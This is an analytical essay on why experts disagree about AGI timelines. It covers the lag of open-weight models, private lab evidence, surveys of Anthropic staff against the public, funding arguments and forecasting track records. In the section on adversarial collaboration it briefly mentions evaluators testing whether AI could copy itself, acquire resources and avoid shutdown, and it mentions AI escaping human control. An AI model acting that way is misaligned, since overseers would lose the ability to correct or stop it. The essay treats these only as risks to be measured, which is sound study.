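Hoskins described academics who had only small models and older public ones. Companies now sell access to very strong models, and academics can download and study others. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best downloadable models with the best closed ones on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi came out on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better downloadable model.

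Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may find it easier to prepare a model for public tests, since they can see the questions. If so, the private tests are the better guide.

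None of these lags comes close to explaining a disagreement of decades. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by 4.4 months on METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete. In that time, the length the best closed models can manage grows by a factor of about 1.74. A professor who used only downloadable models might therefore think AI could manage a seven-hour task when the best closed model could manage a twelve-hour one. She would badly underestimate current AI, but if she extended the trend correctly, her forecast for any later milestone would be only 4.4 months late.

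She could avoid even that mistake by renting a closed model. But money still matters, because companies can run their models on a far larger scale than she can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the difference at "like 10,000x more compute". This is a loose guess, but a thousand copies of a model working for a week may solve problems that one copy can't solve in an afternoon. An academic with a small budget could therefore use the same model as a company researcher and still underestimate what it can do.

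The response to ChatGPT gives the access explanation some support. ESPAI's forecasts became much shorter between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT let anyone try a strong model for free. But OpenAI had been renting out closely related models for months before ChatGPT came out, at prices most researchers could afford. Many of the researchers who changed their minds probably could have afforded to try these models earlier but had no reason to. GPT-4 also came out between the two surveys, so some of them were responding to a better model.

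Some people with plenty of money and access have doubted scaling too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025. He had access to far more computing power than any university, and argued for years that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

### What outsiders still can't see

Companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, so his figures can't show how far outsiders are behind the strongest models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world "can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". The company proposed regularly publishing figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides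 its computing power.

Private results could matter much more than a lag of a few months if they change people's estimates of how fast AI is improving. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump, but that argument no longer worked once he added the unreleased models.

Suppose a professor thinks AGI requires as much progress as the field would make in twenty years at its 2024 pace. If she learns that the pace has doubled and will stay doubled, her forecast should fall to ten years. METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which would put her forecast between just under seven years and about fifteen. Private information about the pace of progress could therefore shorten her forecast by a decade, while seeing each new model four months sooner would shorten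 it by four months.

The best case for the access explanation is that outsiders can miss an acceleration in AI progress, and there is some evidence that they have. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These people follow AI for a living and had no professional reason to play down its progress. If they missed the acceleration from outside, an academic with less time for the subject could easily have missed it too.

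But the public knew more than this suggests. In August Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which put the speed-up just below two and added that it might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version could have guessed anything from 1.2 to 1.9, but the company had told them that AI was speeding up its work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said it was plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

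Since November 5, anyone has been able to read METR's main conclusion for free, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. METR said some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is believable, since a rival could use details about training, but a skeptical professor still has to trust Anthropic's data and METR's account of it.

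Full access might not settle the matter for her. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. Cotra (2026) had not seen the unredacted version, but wrote the next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She now works at METR, but had not worked on the assessment.

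The LEAP panel gave its median of 2050 in the spring, before any of this evidence came out. If lack of access was keeping its forecasts long, they should become much shorter when the panel next answers the same question. If they barely change, either the experts don't trust the new evidence or their forecasts depend on something else. For example, the experts might reasonably think that faster progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence of progress on the tasks that are hardest for AI.

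### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Anthropic has compared its own employees with people who have never seen its private models. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

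*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that in August 2026 a polling company questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, and 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll. Both groups estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They largely agreed about what AI could already do.

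This agreement counts against the simplest version of the access explanation. If the public expected slower progress because it had only seen weak models, it should also have underestimated what AI could do now. Instead, the two groups had similar views of AI's current abilities but disagreed about how much it would progress over the next four years.

The comparison is imperfect because the public could answer "don't know", while employees could only skip questions. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the public said they didn't know, and Sacher and colleagues left them out. Counting them all as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%. The public also isn't a good substitute for academics, who know far more about AI and might disagree with employees for other reasons.

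Inside knowledge still plausibly explains much of the gap, because the staff have watched AI change their own jobs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. It also tracked the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff said a suitable task took them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who used AI at work. Two people can agree that AI writes good code and still expect very different things from it if only one of them has seen it take over most of a week's work.

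But the staff also chose to work there. Someone who expects AI to make great discoveries soon has an obvious reason to apply to Anthropic, and she could have expected this before she started. Self-selection also fits the agreement about the present, because she could see today's models exactly as her neighbors do and disagree only about AI's future.

The effect of a financial stake is harder to assess. Employees who own shares in the company gain if people believe that AI will improve quickly, and by early November the company had publicly filed for an initial public offering. Employees have little reason to exaggerate in an internal poll, but a stake can affect what people believe as well as what they say. This could be true even of the many employees who expected AI to do most of their own work, because the company hopes to sell AI that can do that, however uncomfortable the prospect is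 for them.

Comparing forecasts across departments would help separate these explanations. A researcher and a recruiter at Anthropic both chose the company and may both own shares, but the researcher sees far more of the unreleased results. If the researcher expected much faster progress than the recruiter, inside knowledge would be the most likely reason. If both expected the same pace, self-selection or money would look more important, although colleagues' opinions could also spread between departments. Asking new employees in their first week would show how many arrived with short forecasts.

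The public can also change its expectations without access to anything private. When the polling company repeated the survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

### Forecasts that depend on neglected research

Someone who thinks AGI is late because the necessary science lacks money assumes that more funding would speed progress. Grace and colleagues asked about the effect of halving each of five inputs to AI progress, including funding. Respondents ranked funding in the middle, behind the falling cost of computing, and thought all five inputs had contributed substantially.

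The survey gives the underfunding argument only general support, because respondents considered less past funding for the whole field, while the argument is about more future funding for a neglected part of it. Respondents also rated progress in algorithms among the least important inputs, which suggests that a shortage of ideas wasn't holding the field back. However, a researcher could consistently believe that computing drove progress in the last decade and that new ideas will drive it in the next.

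An older survey asked more directly what extra money would do. *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel, reported the views of 21 people who attended a 2009 conference on AGI. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. When asked to imagine that the field had received $100 billion in extra funding (or $1 billion, which some of them read because of a typing error), respondents changed their dates by only a few years. They were especially doubtful about spending a huge sum on just a few approaches.

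Later events count against that doubt. Companies have since spent far more than $100 billion, mostly on one approach. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who talked to both GPT-4.5 and a human for five minutes picked the model as the human 73% of the time. This was a short version of the test, but the result came 15 years before the survey's median date. The survey had only 21 respondents, all interested enough in AGI to attend a conference about it, so we can't infer from it what the field believed. But it does show that experts can badly underestimate what money will achieve, which is a reason for caution about any forecast that depends on a lack of it.

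AI as a whole is clearly not short of money, so the modern argument is usually that the money goes to the wrong research. In June 2024 François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of abstract reasoning for AI, said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. He thought it had led companies to stop publishing their best research, and that large language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Yet by 2025 Chollet expected AGI within about five years, so he evidently thought someone would pursue the neglected ideas soon.

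Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, makes a similar argument and has much longer forecasts. In 2018 he predicted that a robot that seemed as intelligent as a dog would arrive in 2048, and that he wouldn't live to see one that understood people as well as a six-year-old does. In his 2025 essay "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", he wrote that companies were spending enormous sums on teaching humanoid robots from videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and videos record none of what they detect. Engineers spent decades learning to capture speech and images before neural networks could learn from them, and Brooks sees no comparable tradition of capturing touch.

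Brooks's argument is specific enough for others to check, and better access to chatbots would not address it. How much it should lengthen a forecast depends on the definition of AGI. A robot that can't feel what it is holding will struggle to rewire a house, so the argument is a good reason to expect full automation of labor to come late. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so AGI in that sense could arrive without any progress on touch.

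Anyone who makes this kind of argument also has to explain why the neglect will last. Investors have a strong reason to look for whatever current systems lack, and LeCun left Meta to start a company to build systems that learn how the physical world works. The neglect might last because basic science benefits everyone, so no company can keep enough of the profit to justify paying for it. It might also last because companies will keep spending on language models as long as those models bring in revenue. Both explanations are reasonable, but they are predictions about funding, and a forecaster who relies on them should say how much earlier she would expect AGI if the money came.

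Critics could suspect a motive here as well, since scientists who say their field is underfunded would benefit from being believed. But if early dates attract funding, as Taylor argued, that motive should lead them to give short forecasts. In 2006 Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, gave a talk called "Ten Years to the Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)".

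## What explains the disagreement if motives do not?

Experts could disagree about AGI even if they were all honest, well informed and equally well funded. They may start with different assumptions about how often the world changes quickly, have different ideas about what drives AI progress, or want different amounts of proof before they believe a surprising claim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review, supports this account by reporting that colleagues with much the same training and the same evidence can still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Funding and access can't easily explain a disagreement between colleagues.

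Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, for example, had worked together at Epoch AI but disagreed in early 2025 about when AI would push American economic growth above 5% a year. Barnett expected it within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil thought it would take 30 years or more. They discussed a puzzle in which one of 16 files holds a password and an empty file means that every lower-numbered file is empty too, so the password must be in the last file. Language models that could recall obscure theorems opened the files at random. Erdil took such failures as a sign that the models lacked something deep, but Barnett thought researchers might fix the failures within a few years.

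Starting assumptions can matter more than people expect. Before looking at any evidence about AI, one researcher might give AGI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, and another might give it a 20% chance. Suppose they then see a new result and agree that it is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive in that time as if it won't. The first should now say 9% and the second 71%. They interpreted the result the same way, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 to 62 percentage points. Someone who heard only the new estimates might accuse the first researcher of ignoring the evidence.

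### How much of the spread is disagreement

Some of the spread in experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between experts. On many questions, LEAP's panelists gave a range as well as a central estimate, so Murphy and colleagues could separate the two. Across those questions, differences between forecasters accounted for 51% of the variation and each forecaster's own uncertainty for 49%.

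For example, one forecaster might expect AGI around 2040 and another around 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance between the forecasters is 10² = 100, the average squared distance of their dates from the midpoint, 2050. The variance within each forecast is also 10² = 100. By the law of total variance, the total is their sum, 200, so disagreement accounts for half of it.

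If both forecasters kept their central dates twenty years apart but became more certain, so that their standard deviations fell to 5 years, the variance within each forecast would be 25, and disagreement would account for 80% of the total (100 / 125). If their standard deviations rose to 20 years instead, the variance within each forecast would be 400, and disagreement would account for 20% (100 / 500).

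LEAP's split therefore compares how far apart the experts are with how unsure each of them is. It can't show why they disagree, because a forecast pushed back ten years by wounded pride would count the same as one pushed back ten years by a careful argument about training data. But it suggests a limit on what motives can explain. Even if pride and money caused every difference between the panelists' central estimates, a large part of the variation would still come from each panelist's own uncertainty.

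The split also varied by question. For the share of work hours that generative AI would assist, the forecasters' own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 53% for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that would come from drugs discovered with AI, their uncertainty accounted for 41% of the variation for 2030 and 48% for 2040. None of the questions was about when AGI will arrive, so we can't tell from these results whether disagreement would account for more or less than half of the variation in AGI dates. The panelists gave only three points of each range, so the split depends partly on the curves that Murphy and colleagues fitted to them.

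### The same AI, different economies

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how it will affect the economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, they surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

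Respondents estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. They then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, first overall and then assuming each scenario.

Even when they assumed the same rapid progress, with powerful AI by 2030, the experts disagreed widely about economic growth. The median economist expected the economy to grow by 3.5% a year in 2050. The median AI expert expected 5.3%, but a quarter of the AI experts expected 3.1% or less and another quarter expected 10% or more. The experts had different ideas about how quickly businesses would adopt AI, what else would hold back production, and how far AI could speed up research.

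Karger and colleagues used the same kind of calculation as LEAP, with an extra step for the scenarios. Differences between the scenarios accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the experts' forecasts of growth in 2050. Disagreement between experts accounted for about 27%, compared with 51% in LEAP, and individuals' own uncertainty accounted for nearly all the rest. The researchers concluded that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do, rather than on how soon it will exist.

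The calculation probably exaggerates how much of the disagreement is about economics, because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, and the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Suppose one economist expects the rapid scenario's abilities to arrive in 2032 and another thinks they will never arrive. Neither expects rapid progress by 2030, so the difference between their growth forecasts for 2050 would count as a disagreement about economics, even though it comes from their different expectations about AI.

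The study still helps explain some disagreements about AGI. Erdil and Barnett measured the arrival of transformative AI by economic growth, and two people who use this measure can give very different dates while expecting the same models in 2030. As in LEAP, the differences between groups were small compared with those within them, so it would be hard to predict an expert's forecast from her profession.

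### What happened when opponents argued for weeks

If experts disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's reasons, a long discussion should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides work together to find out why they disagree. It published the results in 2024.

The 22 participants spent about eight weeks discussing the risk that AI poses to humanity. One group, AI experts worried about that risk, gave a median forecast of a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other group, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially toward the other.

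The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

The two groups agreed about much else. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example by causing a large fall in population or very low well-being. They disagreed mainly about how soon such harm might come and how likely AI was to escape human control. They also started from different assumptions.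 The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that a prediction of extinction needs very strong evidence, while the worried experts thought that creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous by default.

This dispute was about danger, between people who largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, so it is only indirect evidence about why people disagree on AGI dates. They may have stayed far apart after eight weeks because they honestly started from very different assumptions, or because they were too proud to back down.

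Argument seems to change some minds. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) attributes his new forecast of superintelligence by 2030 to debating the question with people and to watching AI improve in fields where a computer can check the answer. Because both happened at the same time, we can't tell how much the debates alone would have changed his mind.

### The premises people state in public

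Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to look for the sources of disagreement in what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI. The models identified each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. The researchers then compared optimists with pessimists on three subjects.

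The models compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments about whether AI threatens humanity's survival and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82% of the pairs. The disagreements arose mainly from forecasts and causal claims. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about how fast AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

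Arguments about jobs were also mainly about forecasts and causes, but values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions. One guest cited evidence that artificial partners reduce loneliness. Another accepted the evidence but doubted that comfort from a machine was the kind of good people should be measuring, and more research on loneliness wouldn't settle that disagreement.

We should treat the exact figures cautiously. In 76% of cases, the argument for a conclusion relied on at least one premise that the guest hadn't stated and the language models had to infer. Two human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers. The guests were people one podcaster found interesting. The subject was AI's risks rather than its timing, although both involve how soon AI becomes more capable.

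Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and they point out that what people say may not match their private reasoning. A guest protecting his career would be unlikely to say so on a podcast. He would offer a forecast or a causal claim, and the models would record it like anyone else's. The results show what people would have to discuss to resolve the argument, but a motive could still have influenced which premises each guest found convincing.

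### Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil

In November 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil, who was by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their forecasts on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about whether an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel gives Erdil's figure as around 20%, though Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years.

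Erdil traced the difference to what he called the software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI companies have a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data from the real world. Better AI systems use these resources more efficiently to do AI research, which produces even better systems, and the cycle continues through many tenfold improvements before it runs out. This might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give the scenario a high probability.

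Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, although it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and as it did, he expected today's weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly.

We can divide this forecast into two steps, the automation of research and the acceleration that might follow. Suppose one forecaster gives the first step an 80% chance by 2029 and the second a 70% chance if the first happens. The chance of both is then 56%. If another forecaster gives them 60% and 30%, it is 18%. Both think research will probably be automated by 2029, but the first forecaster's chance of an explosion is about three times the second's.

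Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation between two of the research group's fellows, covers some of the bottlenecks that could affect the second step. One is that important ideas, including the transformer, only show their value at a large scale. If so, a million automated researchers who could run only small experiments might overlook the next one. Another is a shortage of data, and a third is that AI might excel in the laboratory but not in the real world. Tom Davidson, one of the fellows, doubts that either of the last two would stop an intelligence explosion. The fellows also discuss why the data that would settle these questions is inside AI companies, so greater access might narrow this disagreement.

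Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge. Someone who gave an explosion a 20% chance would move to about 55% after seeing evidence five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Yet their dates sound far apart. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

Part of this gap comes from using medians. If you think a fast route to AGI has a 55% chance of succeeding within three years, your median falls within those three years. If you give the fast route a 20% chance and expect every other route to take at least ten years, your median is more than ten years away. So a modest disagreement about the fast route can put two forecasters' medians more than a decade apart if their estimates are on opposite sides of 50%.

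Money doesn't explain Erdil's and Kokotajlo's positions well. When Patel interviewed Erdil in 2025, Erdil was launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. A founder of such a company would benefit if investors thought full automation was close, yet a section of the interview was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. Both may have other motives, including reputation. AI 2027, for example, made Kokotajlo famous for expecting AGI soon.

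Erdil has since shortened his forecast and joined a leading laboratory. A lot of new evidence appeared over the same period and changed the forecasts of many people who hadn't switched jobs. It may explain his change too, although a critic could attribute that to his new colleagues or salary.

### Standards of proof

Experts can also disagree because they are answering different questions about the evidence. One says what she thinks will probably happen, while another says what researchers have established. Cotra (2026) explains in *Science and speculation* why the answers can differ so much.

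Cotra compares science with a court. A judge may exclude rumors about where the defendant was, even if they would help a sensible person guess whether he was guilty. Scientists also have strict rules about what counts as evidence, so science reaches conclusions more slowly than a perfectly rational individual would. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but Cotra places the scientific consensus on global warming roughly eighty years later.

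She thinks there are good reasons for these rules. People will never fully agree about their starting assumptions, so scientists try to collect evidence strong enough to convince them anyway. Science also has to work when researchers have biases and conflicts of interest. Nobody can easily check whether a scientist is virtuous, but others can check whether she registered her predictions in advance and whether they can reproduce her results.

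Cotra worries much more about AI than many of its critics, yet she had some sympathy for Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable to guide policy. She fears that governments with looser scientific standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI wisely. But she also thinks that keeping the usual standards could be fatal, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. METR found in a randomized trial that early 2025 AI tools seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When it tried to study later tools, some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they did because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI.

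Cotra is writing about risk, but her argument applies to timelines too. A professor might privately give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and tell a reporter that there is no scientific basis for expecting it. An executive who privately gives the same estimate might say that AGI could be less than ten years away. A reader would think they disagreed and might look for motives to explain why.

Strict standards of evidence don't support a long forecast either, since nobody has established that AGI is decades away. A professor who rejects 2030 as speculation and then confidently says 2070 is applying her standard only to the earlier date. That inconsistency would be better evidence of bias than the strict standard itself.

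Arrhenius is also an example Cotra could choose because he turned out to be right. Many other people have made speculative claims that deserved to be ignored, and a fair test would have to include them. Arrhenius was right about the direction of change but badly wrong about the speed. He thought a large rise in carbon dioxide would take thousands of years at the rate people were burning coal in the 1890s.

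### Direction and speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI. He describes three beliefs common among people who expect superintelligence soon: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each belief includes a direction, such as AI doing more AI research, as well as a speed and a scale.

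Williams favors what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible skeptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do anything a human mind can. They doubt only the speed and scale of the change, and expect AI research to accelerate less, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and society to change more gradually. Williams links to the 2025 interview with Erdil as an example. Many of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey also fit this description, since they thought rapid AI progress was possible but expected it to produce growth of only a few percent a year.

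One of his reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. This is sensible, but the probability we should start with depends on what we compare AI with. It is very low if we compare AI with past predictions of sudden upheaval, and much higher if we ask how often a trend that has lasted several years continues for two more. Neither comparison is obviously right.

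Williams admits that none of the skeptics' arguments is decisive, so he thinks society should take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. He also refuses to dismiss those who believe in it as charlatans, since many are well informed and have good arguments.

His distinction shows that many opponents agree about more than their dates suggest, but predicting the direction correctly isn't much of an achievement. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was right about the direction but wrong about the speed. Anyone deciding whether to prepare for AGI this decade mainly needs to know the speed.

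### Where starting assumptions come from

Starting assumptions may themselves have social causes. An economist learns early in her training that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. An engineer at an AI company has watched one model after another do what the last one couldn't. Both have real evidence, and colleagues who treat that evidence as the obvious place to start. Similarly, Field's respondents may have learned to see AI as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent partly from the people around them.

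Assumptions and social position can therefore both explain the same person's forecast. The economist's long forecast follows from her assumptions about growth, and she holds those assumptions partly because of where she studied. The forecast could still be right, since her department may have taught her something true.

But profession can't be the main source of these assumptions. If it were, LEAP and Karger's study should have found much larger differences between professions than within them. A particular supervisor or group of friends could still have a strong influence, which neither study measured.

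Motives can also influence which assumptions someone chooses. A professor who hopes AGI is far off could compare it with electricity, which took decades to change factories, while an executive who hopes it is near could compare it with ChatGPT, which gained millions of users within days. Both could do this without saying anything false or noticing their own preference. Researchers could test for this by asking people which past technologies AI most resembles, before and after telling them what each comparison implies about when AGI will arrive. If professors and executives chose similar comparisons before and different ones afterward, their preferences would be a likely reason.

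An explanation based on assumptions, like one based on pride, is useful only if it predicts something. If assumptions explain the gap between two groups, people who make the same assumptions should give similar dates for AGI, whichever group they belong to.

Researchers could ask professors and company employees how likely AI is to automate AI research by 2029, and how likely progress is to accelerate sharply if it does. They could also ask how long AGI would take otherwise. If professors and employees who gave the same answers also gave the same dates for AGI, differences in these assumptions would explain the gap between the two groups. If the professors still gave later dates, they might have an assumption that the survey didn't cover, or a motive might be affecting the dates they gave.

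Forecasters should also change their minds when events contradict their assumptions. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If the year ends with AI that has these abilities but has not automated AI research, Kokotajlo should lower his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If AI has taken over the research and progress has accelerated sharply, Erdil should raise his estimate.

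## Do forecasting records show who was biased?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI, but the outcomes of many shorter-range forecasts about AI are now known. They allow a partial test of the charge that career worries led AI experts to underestimate progress. If the charge is right, people with no career in AI should have forecast more accurately.

### The 2022 tournament

In the XPT, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

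| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The career explanation predicts the opposite, because most superforecasters have no AI career to protect.

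An earlier set of forecasts was also too low. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The first results were far higher than the forecasters had thought likely, and *AI forecasting two years in* reports that Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had underestimated progress too.

The tournament's questions on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress, suggest a simpler reason for the superforecasters' errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

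In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A general habit of expecting slow change would explain the superforecasters' results in both fields, whatever they felt about AI.

That habit usually serves forecasters well. The typical participant failed to beat a rule of predicting no change or one of extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. A superforecaster could therefore have misjudged AI by relying on an assumption that works for most other subjects.

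It is also hard to say how bad the four AI misses were. If the outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the least likely outcome guaranteed the other three, the chance was 2.3%. The second figure is probably nearer the truth because the same advances in language models raised all the scores, so the four misses may count for little more than a single miss.

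### Todd's eighteen months

Todd started his October 2026 review with his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had published figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. That August he joined the LEAP panel and answered its questions. He compared his answers with what happened, with the forecasts of other panelists and company leaders, and with those in AI 2027.

One question was about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it had reached 94%, a level he had expected in about 2030.

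Forecasts about programming proved wrong even faster. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterward GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The experts were clearly too cautious, but the small number of problems made their error look more dramatic.

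Other forecasts were closer. Most panelists expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and it did so in April. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

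Overall, Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In the tournament, too, superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did. This is also consistent with LEAP, where experts tend to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two disagree.

Todd's own errors are informative because he had the opposite stake. Critics had accused him of believing company hype about AGI, so fast progress would have vindicated him. Yet of the five LEAP forecasts he scored, two were much too low, and the results for the other three fell within his stated range. Only his median forecast for AI revenue in 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

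He blames two ordinary mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every percentage point on a test as equally hard to gain, but early in a benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score of 2% that doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years, while someone who saw the first doubling and expected two more points every six months would have predicted 10%.

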